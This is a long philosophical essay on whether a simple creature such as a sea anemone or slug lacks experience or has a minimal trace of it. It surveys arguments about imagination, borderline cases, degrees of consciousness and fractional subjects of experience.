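# Telling the absence of experience from a minimal trace of it

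## What is the difference between no experience and a trace of it?

Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is the property a state has when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee or having a headache. Nagel (1974) popularized the phrase in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, arguing that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. He assumed that bats have experience, since they are mammals. But he noted that people gradually lose confidence that animals have experience as they consider ones more remote from themselves, such as wasps and flounders, and that it is very difficult to say in general what would count as evidence of experience.

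Lee writes in *The Light & the Room* that most people think humans, dogs and octopuses are conscious and tables, plants and corporations are not, and that they regard slugs, fetuses and future artificial intelligences as open questions. Two of the possible answers for a slug, that it has no experience and that it has a very small amount, are very close together. To see why they are so hard to tell apart, we first have to separate them from several other things people mean when they call a creature "barely conscious".

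### Defining experience by example

Philosophers have no agreed definition of experience in simpler terms, so they usually point to examples. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) asks the reader to pinch the back of one hand and notice the mild pain, to look around and consider the visual sensations, and to think about whom they would bring back from the dead. The pain, sensations and thoughts share an obvious property. Other things in the same mind seem to lack it, such as the knowledge, unrecalled until a moment ago, that Obama was president in 2010, or the fine adjustments that keep a person upright while walking. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, adds dreams to the positive examples. It also adds negative examples, including the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and the visual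 system's reaction to a display that appears for a few milliseconds before another image masks it. Experience is the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

The method is like teaching someone the word "furniture" by naming chairs and desks and ruling out sinks and vacuum cleaners. It avoids building a theory into the definition. A snail reacts when a finger touches its eyestalk, so it would have experience by definition if "experience" meant sensitivity to stimuli. It would lack experience by definition if the word meant whatever a creature can report through sophisticated introspection. Schwitzgebel wants neither result, and his examples leave open whether a snail has experience.

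This openness makes the definition less useful at the low end of the scale. The positive examples all come from human beings and most are vivid, so they establish what the question is about but don't help find where experience stops. The negative examples are weaker still, since Schwitzgebel says that several of them "presumably" involve no experience. Someone who suspects that a masked image leaves a very faint experience behind can't use the definition to find out whether it does. Schwitzgebel also allows that the concept might survive even if panpsychism were true. In that case, experience or something close to it would be present in all matter, and the supposed negative examples would not be negative.

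### Absence, trace and borderline case

Experience is absent when a state or creature definitely has none. A trace is a minimal amount of experience that is definitely present. In a borderline case, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that experience is present.

Schwitzgebel uses money as a rough parallel. A person with a single penny clearly has money, unlike a person without a cent, even though the penny will buy nothing. But if someone's last dollar is in transit to a creditor, we can know every detail of the transfer and still find no correct yes or no answer to whether that person has money. The penny corresponds to a trace of experience, and the dollar in transit to a borderline case.

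People might describe either a trace of experience or a borderline case of it as "a little bit conscious", and philosophers don't always distinguish the two either. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) reasons that if experience arose gradually, there must have been stages when it was "partly present, partly absent". He then raises the worry that plants and single cells might have "tiny scraps of consciousness". A scrap of consciousness is a trace, so a creature that has one is conscious. "Partly present, partly absent" sounds much more like a borderline case, where we couldn't say outright that the creature is conscious. Godfrey-Smith has less reason than most to mind the difference, because he wants to get beyond simple in-or-out questions, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether a given animal feels anything.

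Lee uses mass as an example. Some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has mass is not a matter of degree. If experience is like mass in both respects, there can be traces of it without any borderline cases. Philosophers dispute whether borderline cases of experience exist. They also dispute whether experience has degrees, which according to Lee, in *Degrees of Consciousness*, depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. There can be a trace of experience even if experience has no degrees, because a trace would then simply be an experience with almost nothing in it.

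A borderline case is also different from a case in which nobody knows the answer. Lee points out that people sometimes use "borderline consciousness" for coma patients, meaning that observers are unsure whether the patient has any experience. The patient may still definitely have some, or definitely have none. A better test might remove the observers' uncertainty, but no test could help where there is no fact of the matter. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious. He thinks that people grasp what experience is only from their own case, and that nothing in this first-person concept fixes how it applies to minds that resemble the human mind more or less closely. On his view, someone who knew everything about how the mind of a monkey, a salmon or a honeybee works would have nothing left to find out. He thinks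 neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer to whether a salmon is conscious, but he does not mean that it is partly conscious, an idea he considers senseless.

### Richness, wakefulness and vague content

The richness of an experience depends on how many senses contribute to it, how detailed it is, and how vivid it is. A person watching a street market has a richer experience than a person lying in a dark, quiet room, but both have experience. Schwitzgebel suggests imagining the visual field shrinking until only a small grey dot remains in the middle. Visual experience becomes less rich as the field shrinks, but it is still present until the dot disappears. So evidence that any experience a creature has must be very poor, because it has few senses or a simple nervous system, does not show whether the creature has experience at all.

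Wakefulness is different from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists several senses in which people call an animal conscious, including being able to sense and respond to the world, being awake and alert, being aware of its own awareness, and there being something it is like to be the animal. An animal can be conscious in one of these senses but not another. A dreaming person is asleep and responds to very little but still has experiences, and a paralysed person may feel a great deal while responding to nothing. The word "sentient" is especially confusing because the encyclopedia entry uses it for the bare capacity to sense and respond, while Godfrey-Smith uses it for organisms that can have felt experience. Calling a shrimp sentient is uncontroversial in the first sense but a substantial claim about its experience in the second.

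Carruthers argues that although wakefulness has degrees, experience need not fade in and out with it. A patient on a hospital trolley may be only just awake as the anaesthetic takes effect, but it is definitely like something to be only just awake.

Carruthers also holds that an experience with vague content is still definitely an experience, as when someone makes out an indeterminate shape in the evening mist or hears a mumble of voices without catching a word. Schwitzgebel, who disagrees with Carruthers about much else, agrees on this. His examples are picturing a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, and having a name on the tip of one's tongue while knowing only its first letter and rough length. None of these is a borderline case of experience. They are also poor guides to what it would be like to have only a trace of experience, because faint or vague perceptions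 usually occur within a rich experience. The person peering into the mist, for example, also feels the cold, hears footsteps and wonders what the shape is.

### States and creatures

Both mental states and whole creatures can be conscious, but a claim about one does not carry over to the other. In *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025) use "creature consciousness" for being awake and responsive to stimulation, and "state consciousness" for the property that separates conscious perceptions and thoughts from unconscious ones. In subliminal perception, a person who is wide awake perceives something unconsciously. Rosenthal and Weisberg conclude that being awake does not by itself show that a creature has any conscious mental states, and they suggest that lizards and frogs may have none.

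Schwitzgebel ties the two notions more closely together. He calls a system conscious if it sometimes enters definitely conscious states, and borderline conscious if it sometimes enters borderline states but never definitely conscious ones. This sense of "conscious creature" is more useful for the present question because it depends on whether the creature ever has experience, not on whether it is awake. An animal that had one brief experience a day, and none in between, would therefore count as a conscious creature.

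A trace of experience could therefore be a barely conscious perception of a very faint tone in a person with a full mental life, or it could occur in an animal whose experiences are all minimal. Laboratory work on human perception deals with the first kind, since its subjects are all conscious. Applying its results to an animal that may have no experience at all requires a further inference.

### What the main theories make of it

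Several theories of what makes a state or creature conscious bear on minimal experience. On global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its content is widely available to other processes in the mind, such as memory, reasoning and speech. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the creature represents itself, in the right way, as being in that state. Integrated information theory identifies experience with integrated information, roughly the information a system carries as a whole beyond what its separate parts carry. On learning-based theories, such as that of Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, an animal has experience if its associative learning is flexible enough. On theories based on a central model for action, the best known of which is Björn Merker's, an animal has experience if its brain maintains a stable model of its body and surroundings and uses it to match needs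 with opportunities.

They can lead to very different conclusions about the same simple animal. Sea anemones are a convenient test. They are cnidarians, like corals and jellyfish, and have nerve nets instead of a brain. Godfrey-Smith describes research on *Hydra*, a small relative, that found four separate nets spread through the body, each with its own role and with no overlap. The researchers suggest that other animals with the polyp form, including anemones, may have a similar arrangement. Now suppose an anemone pulls itself in when something noxious touches it.

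If the anemone has no experience, signals pass through its nerve nets and its muscles contract without it feeling anything, much like the adjustments that keep a walking person upright. A higher-order theory would presumably imply that the anemone has no experience, since it is hard to believe that an anemone represents its own mental states.

If the anemone has a trace of experience, there is something it is like to be an anemone at that moment, though not much. Schwitzgebel imagines "a wee flicker of experience", such as a barely felt impulse to withdraw or, at another time, a general sensation of the current sweeping from right to left. He is illustrating a view he later rejects, and nothing known about anemones supports these particular feelings over others. Claims of this kind fit most naturally with integrated information theory. Godfrey-Smith quotes Christof Koch, one of the theory's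 leading defenders, as holding that any value above zero on its measure brings a correspondingly tiny amount of experience.

The borderline claim is harder to state, because any description of how the contraction feels to the anemone, even "very faintly", describes a trace. The claim is only that "the anemone feels something" is neither definitely true nor definitely false, and that a complete map of its nerve nets would not change that. Global workspace theory could lead to this claim. Jellyfish use neural signals to coordinate whole-body movements, and Schwitzgebel asks whether this is "workspace" enough for consciousness, a question to which the theory has no obvious answer. He mentions cnidarians as possible occupants of the grey zone but does not commit himself to any particular animal.

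There are two reasons it is hard to tell whether an anemone has no experience or a trace of it. The first is that people have trouble imagining its experience from the inside. They ordinarily think about another creature's experience by what Nagel calls sympathetic imagination, putting themselves into a state that resembles the creature's. They draw on human experience to do this, and Nagel doubts that they can reach even a bat's experience by subtracting parts of their own. For an anemone, they would have to subtract nearly everything, and whatever was left would still be a human idea of a dim sensation.

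The other reason is that a minimal amount of experience might be very hard to detect. Scientists look for experience through reports, performance on cognitive tasks and the brain activity that goes with them. Rich experience might be expected to affect these a lot, but a minimal amount might have almost no effect, so Schwitzgebel describes such a state as "almost empirically indistinguishable from lacking consciousness". An anemone, for example, cannot report anything, and it pulls away from a noxious touch whether or not it feels a slight urge to do so.

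## Why does imagination fail at the low end?

Nagel distinguished perceptual, sympathetic and symbolic imagination in a footnote to his bat paper, though he said he would not try to explain how the symbolic kind works. To imagine a thing perceptually, we put ourselves in a conscious state like the one we would be in if we perceived it, as when we picture a lighthouse. To imagine a thing sympathetically, we put ourselves in a conscious state that resembles the thing itself, as when we imagine a friend's toothache by summoning up a faint ache. Sympathetic imagination works only for mental events and states, since a conscious state can resemble a toothache but not a lighthouse.

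The footnote was meant to explain why the link between mind and brain looks accidental even if it is necessary. To imagine a pain without the brain activity that goes with it, someone summons up something like a pain (sympathetic imagination) and pictures a brain without that activity (perceptual imagination). Neither act interferes with the other, so the combination is easy to imagine, and it would be just as easy if pain could never occur without that brain activity.

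The same thing happens with simple animals. A person can picture a sea anemone contracting with a slight urge to withdraw, or contracting with no experience at all. Both are easy to picture, and would be equally easy whether anemones had a trace of experience or none.

### Imagining absence and imagining a trace

Sympathetic imagination begins with a target, such as a friend's toothache. The imaginer then enters a conscious state, judges that it resembles the target, and treats it as a sample of what the target is like.

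We cannot imagine the absence of experience from the inside, because no conscious state resembles having no conscious state. Someone who tries to imagine being a stone will probably imagine darkness, silence and stillness, which are what a person experiences in a dark, quiet room. We can still think about absence in other ways. In *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel says that we imagine dreamless sleep "in a different way, not from the inside". We might picture the sleeper lying still, or just think that the sleeper feels nothing. So when we compare absence with a minimal trace of experience, we think of the first from the outside and the second from the inside, which may make them seem much further apart than they are.

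A trace is an experience, so a conscious state can resemble it, but that state belongs to a human being who is wide awake. Schwitzgebel, for example, used a barely felt impulse to withdraw to illustrate what an anemone might feel. A person who imagines this impulse will probably feel it in some part of the body, as an impulse to get away from something, while knowing that the exercise will soon be over. An anemone's experience might have none of these features. Subtracting them would not help, because people would still be limited to the resources of their own minds. Nagel added that even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in his present constitution would enable him to imagine the experiences of the later stages.

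People are likely to imagine a minimal trace of experience as richer than it would be, which could mislead them in either direction. Some may credit an anemone with something like human discomfort. Others may notice that an anemone could hardly feel that and conclude that it feels nothing, when they have only ruled out the richer experience they imagined.

The imaginer also has no way to check the resemblance. Kleiner argues in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) that even for two human beings, the statement "my colour experience is equal to yours" has no truth value. They can agree to call the colour "blue", confirm that they are seeing the same wavelength, and perhaps find similar groups of neurons active in both brains, but in his view equality between their experiences would still not be well defined. Nagel was more optimistic. He thought that one person can know the quality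 of another's experience if they are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view, and that this is less likely to succeed the less similar they are. On either view, people are very unlikely to learn what, if anything, an anemone experiences by imagining it.

The difficulty of imagining an experience does not show how rich it is. Nagel pointed out that Martians might be unable to imagine human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. Unwin, in *Nagel, Panpsychism and Realism*, uses the example of pigeons, whose colour vision is far more sophisticated than any mammal's. People cannot imagine the hues that pigeons see, yet a pigeon's experience might be richer than a human's in some respects. If an anemone has any experience, it could be hard to imagine because it is so foreign, because there is so little of it, or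 both.

### Why borderline cases turn into definite ones

Borderline cases cause a different problem. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), Carruthers writes that we can hardly imagine having a mental state of which we are only partly aware. A witness to a mugging may say she was "only partly aware" of what was going on, but she means that she took in only part of the event. Her experience was definitely present. Carruthers concludes that we can't make sense of degrees of phenomenal consciousness. By "degrees" he means partial presence, so his conclusion applies to borderline cases but doesn't rule out a minimal trace of experience.

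Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Why Is It So Difficult to Imagine In-Between Cases of Conscious Experience?*, a blog post about this passage, admits that he can't imagine a borderline state either. He thinks this is because of how imagining works. When we imagine a kind of experience, we create a new experience, part of which must be analogous to the one we want to imagine. He calls this part the "occurrent analog". For seeing red it is a visual image of redness, and for seeing something hazily in the dark it is an image of a hazy object. We feel that we have succeeded only once we have a suitable analog, and a suitable analog must itself be a definite experience. So whenever we try to imagine an experience, we either fail or imagine a definite one.

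This is close to Nagel's account of sympathetic imagination, but it adds a standard of success, and that standard excludes borderline cases. Someone trying to imagine a borderline state might conceivably enter one by dozing off halfway through. But they would have no definite experience to compare with the target, so they would presumably think the attempt had failed.

Suppose a person in dreamless sleep has no experience. Shortly after waking, they are definitely conscious. Schwitzgebel observes that we imagine this transition as "nothing – nothing – nothing – something – something – something". Now suppose that for ten seconds in the middle it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the person has any experience. To imagine any one of those seconds, we would either supply some sensation, such as warmth or a murmur of voices, or leave a blank. The imagined series would therefore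 jump from nothing to something even if the real transition did not.

Memory doesn't help either. A reader who commented on *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* proposed retinal surgery under local anaesthetic as a borderline case. The reader remembered hearing the surgeon and the anaesthesiologist talk during the operation, but had not been aware of what they were saying, and the experience had not been continuous. Schwitzgebel replied that a person who definitely has some experience, even only a little, is definitely conscious. The operation might have included borderline moments, but there would be nothing definite that they were like, so they would be hard to grasp. Any moment the patient could recall as feeling a certain way would already count as definite.

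### The comparison with Berkeley and the paradoxical demand

Schwitzgebel compares the inference from "we can't imagine borderline cases" to "there are none" with an argument from a dialogue by George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that material objects exist only as ideas in minds. In the dialogue, Philonous asks Hylas whether he can conceive of a tree existing outside all minds. Hylas thinks he can, until Philonous points out that the tree he is thinking of is in his own mind. Hylas then admits he can't conceive of any such object outside a mind.

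Few philosophers accept the argument. Any tree I conceive of is conceived of by someone, but only because I am conceiving of it, and the tree's existence doesn't depend on that. Schwitzgebel offers a simpler argument with the same flaw, that everything that exists must have a shape because everything I can visually imagine has at least a vague one. This would mean that numbers and democracy don't exist. The shape comes from testing for existence by forming a visual image. Likewise, when we test for borderline experience by trying to imagine it from the inside, the definiteness comes from the test.

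The comparison may be unfair to Berkeley. A day after publishing the post, Schwitzgebel added that Margaret Atherton and Samuel Rickless thought he had read the passage uncharitably. On Rickless's reading, the argument has more steps and depends on the doubtful premise that anything we conceive of is an idea. Schwitzgebel replied that he needed only a clear example of a bad argument, whether or not it was Berkeley's. That seems right, since the example about shape doesn't depend on Berkeley.

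In his later work, Schwitzgebel also asks why people want to imagine borderline cases. Before they accept that a snail might be one, they want to know what its state would be like. He calls this demand paradoxical because there is nothing definite that it is like to be in a borderline state. If someone could say what it was like, it would not be borderline. He compares the demand to insisting that a "kind of green" shade match a sample of definite green before we accept that it is borderline.

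Schwitzgebel thinks we can still conceive of borderline cases in a weaker sense. We can imagine a clear case of experience from the inside, think of a clear case of absence from the outside, and suppose that something lies between them. His analogy is a schoolchild who, on first hearing of imaginary numbers, objects that nobody can count 3*i* sheep. The child is right about the sheep, but mathematicians can define imaginary numbers without contradiction and use them in physics. The analogy is weak in one respect, because mathematicians have exact rules for imaginary numbers and nobody has a comparable theory of borderline experience. Schwitzgebel concedes that he has little positive to say about borderline states and could say more if he knew which theory of consciousness was correct.

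One reader objected that Schwitzgebel's definition of experience allows only for "yes" and "no". Schwitzgebel replied that we could define artworks by clear examples of what is and isn't an artwork, and there could still be borderline artworks. This answers the objection but doesn't show that borderline experience exists, because clear examples on both sides leave open whether there is anything in between.

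### Carruthers's reply

Carruthers replied in the comments on Schwitzgebel's 2020 post that he had not intended the passage, at least by itself, as an argument that degrees of consciousness are impossible. His point was that our concept of experience is a first-person concept, and that we can't use it to conceive of degrees. He agrees that if this concept picked out a special property, which philosophers call qualia, that property might exist by degrees in other creatures for all we can conceive.

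But Carruthers thinks there are no qualia. He holds that the concept picks out a kind of perceptual content that is broadcast widely in the mind, as in global workspace theory. Other animals broadcast such content in different forms and to different degrees, but he thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether that makes them conscious, and that nothing significant depends on this.

Schwitzgebel and Carruthers therefore agree that failing to imagine borderline cases of experience does not show that there are none. Schwitzgebel thinks experience is a single property with blurred boundaries, and that a snail might be a borderline case. Carruthers, however, thinks that once we know how the snail's mind uses its perceptual information, there is no further fact about whether it has experience.

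### Does the explanation support borderline cases?

People who imagine waking up will imagine nothing and then something, whether there is a sharp line between absence and experience or a wide band of borderline states. The observation is about equally probable on both hypotheses, so it should barely change the odds between them. The occurrent analog thus removes an argument against borderline cases but gives none for them. Schwitzgebel accepts this and says that his case "rests on entirely different grounds", mainly that experience seems to depend on physical or functional quantities that vary by small steps.

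The explanation also assumes that people can have the concept of experience without fully understanding experience. The philosopher Philip Goff argues that attending to a conscious state in the right way reveals its essence. If he is right, we may not be ignorant about borderline cases, and our failure to conceive of them would be better evidence that they don't exist. Schwitzgebel responds that introspection is imperfect and doesn't reveal the physical or functional basis of experience. He also doubts that knowing a thing's essence requires knowing its borderline cases. Someone might know that gold is the element with 79 protons but not know whether an atom counts as gold if some of its protons are held at an intermediate distance from the rest.

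Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have used the concept of consciousness itself to argue against borderline cases, and these arguments need a separate answer. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2020 post, Simon said he found the comparison with Berkeley helpful but had never thought the argument from unimaginability was the most compelling one for his side.

None of this helps much in deciding whether the anemone has experience. If failing to imagine borderline experience doesn't rule it out, failing to imagine a trace of experience doesn't rule that out either. But a pebble's experience is even harder to imagine than an anemone's, and few people would take that as a reason to think pebbles have any.

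### Akins on bats

Imagination may also lead people to attribute experience to a creature that has none. A person who tries to imagine a creature's experience starts from their own point of view and changes what it contains. However much they change, they will not discover that the creature has no point of view.

Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, used neuroscientific data to argue that bats, whose experience Nagel took for granted, may not have a point of view. Allen-Hermanson sets out her argument in detail in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* before criticizing it. Akins argued against the intuitive idea, which Allen-Hermanson associates with Richard Dawkins, that echolocation gives bats a three-dimensional model of the world much as vision does for people. She thought that what a bat hears is probably not a less detailed version of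 what we see.

Akins imagined a tiny pilot inside the bat, the "wingflapper", who flies it by reading dials that show how far away a target is, in which direction, whether it is good to eat and how fast the bat is flying. The dials correspond to areas of the bat's auditory cortex. But a fairly simple control system could do the pilot's job, with rules such as one that triggers a sharp upward turn whenever a large object looms ahead. Akins also noted that a hunting bat seems to drop information as soon as it no longer needs it, so that in the last phase of the chase it knows the range of its prey very precisely and probably little else. If simple rules explain the bat's behaviour, we need not suppose that it represents a world of objects. She inferred that it may have no point of view on such a world, though she presented this as a reasonable reading of the data, not as something she had proved.

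Allen-Hermanson argues that the evidence points the other way. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues with the calls of the final phase or goes back to those of the approach, as if it remembered what it was chasing. If it were following a fixed sequence, it would start its search again from the beginning. In one experiment, bats changed their flight and calls when an obstacle appeared in their usual corridor, then gradually stopped reacting to it, presumably because they had updated a map of the space. Bats also see better than Akins assumed. The little brown bat, the species she focused on, can avoid strings two millimetres thick by sight in dim light when partially deafened. So even if echolocation were unconscious, a bat might still have visual experience.

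Allen-Hermanson concludes that bats are almost certainly conscious. His evidence is good reason to think that bats represent objects and places. To conclude that they also have experience, he needs a theory, which he and Akins both seem to accept, that connects experience with representations available for flexible use. Without this theory, even a bat that followed simple rules might have experience. He cites the zoologist Donald Griffin's point that human reflexes, such as sneezes, can come with experience.

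Akins was probably wrong about bats, but her argument is still a useful warning about simpler animals. Imagining being a bat would have felt the same if she had been right. If a mammal's experience is open to question on these grounds, we should trust our empathy even less with an anemone, whose behaviour gives much less reason to think it represents objects.

Unwin gives empathy a larger role. He suggests that when we judge a creature to be conscious, we partly express an empathic attitude towards it, much as some philosophers think moral judgements express feelings. He thinks it makes no sense to wonder whether something is conscious without wondering whether we can empathize with it, though he does not mean that bats are conscious only because we judge them to be. We can empathize with bats and pigeons up to a point but not with pebbles at all, so he regards the idea of a conscious pebble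 as almost unintelligible.

Unwin's own discussion raises a difficulty for this view. He quotes a poem by Ted Hughes that imagines a pebble growing dimly aware of the sun, and says it only shows that the poetic imagination has a very wide reach. But if a good enough poet can empathise with a pebble, it is hard to see how empathy could separate creatures with a trace of experience from things with none. Unwin also says that we would never attribute colour experience to pigeons if their eyes and brains did not resemble ours, so we seem to attribute it mainly because of those similarities.

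### Objective phenomenology

Nagel ended his paper by proposing an objective phenomenology, a way of describing experience that would not depend on empathy or imagination. It would describe at least part of what an experience is like in terms that a being incapable of having it could understand. He suggested beginning with humans and trying to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He expected little from loose comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet". He thought structural features of perception were more promising, although describing them would leave something out. A blind person could learn, for example, that orange looks more like red than like green.

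Tümkaya, in *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*, interprets the proposal as a route to a scientific account of experience, which people could reach only by revising their everyday conception of themselves. Later authors have worked on parts of the project. In *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (2013), Atkins returns to the comparison Nagel dismissed and uses Charles Sanders Peirce's vocabulary to identify a structure that seeing scarlet shares with hearing a trumpet's blare. He also distinguishes the vividness of an experience from the intensity of a quality. That distinction could help at the low end, where people easily confuse a faint quality with a faint experience.

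Allen-Hermanson thinks a modest version of objective phenomenology already exists. Scientists can work out that a monkey doesn't experience infrared light, because its eyes don't detect it. If an animal can tell red from green, they can infer that it probably experiences the two colours differently. He considers this version true but almost trivial, since even dualists can accept it. In *A bat without qualities?* (1993), Akins is more ambitious. She rejects the idea that science could reveal the structure of an experience and still leave out how it feels, because she doubts we can separate the feel of an experience from what it represents.

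These proposals help to describe an experience that we already believe is there. The inference about infrared light identifies what is missing from a monkey's experience, if it has any, but the same inference would apply equally well to a camera. Structural descriptions are also least useful for the simplest experiences. A single sensation that varied only in strength would have almost no structure to describe, and a light meter's reading varies in the same way. So far, objective phenomenology has given us some ways to describe experiences that we can't imagine, but no way to tell a trace of experience from none.

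## Does consciousness come in degrees, and is there a smallest amount?

If experience comes in amounts that can fall smoothly to zero, as a light meter's reading can, then a trace of it is a low value on a scale and its absence is zero. People might then be able to measure the difference between the two, even though they can't imagine it. Some philosophers deny that experience comes in amounts, and those who accept that it does disagree about what increases or decreases.

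### The comparison with United Nations membership

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), argue against the common practice of ranking coma, anaesthesia, sleep and ordinary waking life as levels on a single scale. They prefer to describe such states along several dimensions, and they doubt that the idea of degrees of consciousness is coherent. On the usual conception, a creature is conscious if and only if it has a subjective point of view. They think having a point of view is more like belonging to the United Nations than like being healthy, because membership does not come in degrees. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, is as much a member as India. Likewise, an alert person may be conscious of more than a mildly sedated person without being more conscious.

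Hohwy argues again in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) that subjective experience cannot be partial. His claim still allows for a trace of experience, but a creature with only a trace would be as much a conscious creature as any other, however little its experience contained.

Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied in a commentary that consciousness might have many dimensions, each with degrees. Godfrey-Smith sides with them and compares consciousness with biological complexity. Organisms vary in the complexity of their bodies, genes and life cycles, so nobody can rank them all from most to least complex, but complexity still has degrees. He therefore agrees with Bayne and colleagues that consciousness has no single scale, but disagrees with them about whether it has degrees. Bayne and colleagues answered the commentary in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard*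 (2016). One point in dispute was whether awareness of a perceptual content has degrees, so that someone who glimpses a face could be more or less conscious of it.

Consciousness could vary by degrees along many dimensions and still be all-or-nothing, like membership of the United Nations. Member states differ by degrees in population, wealth and influence, but none is a partial member. Godfrey-Smith notes that an opponent of degrees could accept everything in a 2020 paper by Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton, which describes several dimensions of animal consciousness. The opponent would say that every animal in the paper definitely has experience and that the animals differ only in how rich it is.

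Godfrey-Smith also questions the premise about points of view. He thinks a point of view can become more or less definite, and he compares experience with life. Biologists came to see life as a cluster of capacities related to metabolism and reproduction, rather than as something that must be either present or absent. Viruses have only some of these capacities. If experience is a cluster too, some simple animals may have only part of it. They would then be borderline cases, but this would give us no reason to think that any of them has a trace of experience.

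### More of what?

In *The Light & the Room*, Lee traces part of the disagreement to an ambiguity in the common metaphor that a creature is conscious if "the lights are on inside". Consciousness could be the light, meaning whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, or the whole illuminated room, meaning the particular way the creature feels. Rooms differ in many ways, but it is hard to see what it would mean for one whole room to be greater than another in the relevant sense. Lee compares this to trees, which vary in height, age and number of leaves, though no tree is more of a tree than another. But the light might have a dimmer switch, and if it does, one creature could be more conscious than another in a sense that goes beyond having richer experiences.

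Lee also holds that something can have many dimensions and still come in degrees, as health and athleticism do. Someone who is better off in every respect is healthier, though people may disagree about how to compare a bad heart with a bad back. Similarly, a human being might be more conscious than a snail even if there were no clear answer to whether a bee is more conscious than a trout.

Lee thinks we need to know what consciousness is to find out whether it comes in degrees. On his account, one creature is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever consciousness is. On global workspace theory, he suggests, consciousness is the workspace, and the contents of experience are the information in it. A person whose workspace is almost empty would then have an experience with little content, but would be no less conscious. Degrees of consciousness would have to come from the workspace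 itself, perhaps from how many other processes it reaches. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee argues that most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees.

Some adjectives apply in degrees but still have a definite lower edge. "Tall" and "wet" both come in degrees, but a tall person has to exceed some standard, while a towel needs only a little water to be wet. Linguists call adjectives like "wet" minimal-standard adjectives. Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* (2026) that "conscious" can work this way. If it does, a slug with a trace of experience is conscious, though it may be less conscious than a dog. The philosopher William Lycan takes a similar position in *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, a piece for the Institute of Art and Ideas. He thinks awareness of one's own mental states has degrees, and that any degree of it is enough for there to be something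 it is like to be in the state.

This seems to be the best answer to the worry that degrees of consciousness make no sense. It doesn't show that consciousness has degrees, though, because we can't learn what the property is like from grammar.

### Fractions of an experience

Nick Bostrom's *Quantity of Experience* (2006) is about degrees in the number of experiences, rather than in their richness or brightness. Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state would have two experiences rather than share one. He then assumes that running the right computation is enough for experience, and considers systems that run it with unreliable parts or varying amounts of parallelism. He concludes that there can be a fractional number of experiences, all exactly alike in quality.

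Suppose a conscious computer has wires and switches that each consist of two halves lying side by side. There is one computer when nothing separates the halves, and there are two computers doing the same thing when the halves are perfectly insulated from each other. If we add the insulation gradually, any single moment we pick for the second experience to appear seems arbitrary, so perhaps the quantity of experience rises smoothly from one to two.

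If the same reasoning works for quantities below one, there could be a tenth of a toothache. It would hurt exactly as much as a whole one, and the sufferer would make all the same judgements about it, so nobody could discover by introspection that the quantity was low. A creature's experience could then be very rich in the ordinary sense even if there was very little of it in Bostrom's sense. Most people who wonder whether a slug feels anything have something very different in mind from a low quantity in this sense.

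Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, cite Bostrom as a precedent for their view that conscious subjects needn't come in whole numbers. By a subject they mean a bundle of experiences that someone has together. They distinguish an intermediate number, such as exactly 0.3589 of a subject, from a number that is indeterminate between zero and one. Suppose we knew that a global workspace of size 1,000 gave no subject, a workspace of size 2,000 gave exactly one subject, and everything in between was definitely intermediate. We could then give each size in between a value between 0 and 1, but it would still be open whether the values rose in a straight line or along a curve.

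They also explain why such fractions are hard to accept. Their character Marcel is tasting tea and a madeleine while remembering his childhood in Combray. If we take away the warmth of the tea and the taste of the cake, he is still one subject with fewer experiences, not a third of a subject. We can reduce his memory of a bedroom to a glimmering flame, and then to a glow of uncertain colour, but he remains one whole subject until the last experience goes.

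Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. But they say they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractional subjects from a naturalistic view of the mind. They defend only the weaker claim that the number of subjects can be either fractional or indeterminate, which seems wise. Bostrom's computer example doesn't require fractions, because someone could equally well call a half-insulated machine a borderline case of two experiences. People who doubt that computation is enough for experience can reject the example altogether.

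### Zero, least amounts and errors of measurement

Even if experience comes in amounts that we can represent with numbers, the scale may have no place for its absence. A scale of mass has a true zero, which means no mass at all, and four kilograms is twice as much as two. The decibel scale has no point that stands for silence. A person with good hearing may just hear a sound of 0 decibels, and each halving of the sound pressure lowers the level by about another six decibels, without end. If researchers built a scale of experience by asking people which of two experiences was more vivid, it might likewise rank faint experiences below strong ones but have no point that stood for having none.

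If there is a true zero, there may or may not be a smallest amount above it. Money in a bank account goes up in cents, so the smallest positive amount is one cent. Lengths, at least as mathematicians treat them, have no smallest positive value, because any positive length can be halved, and repeated halving brings it as close to zero as we like. There can also be a gap above zero and still no smallest positive amount. Suppose the possible amounts are zero and every number greater than 3, but not 3 itself. Then 3.1 has 3.01 below it, which has 3.001 below it, and so on.

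Even if there is no smallest amount of experience, there can be a sharp line between its absence and its presence. Length has no smallest positive value, but every length is either zero or greater than zero, so there are no borderline cases.

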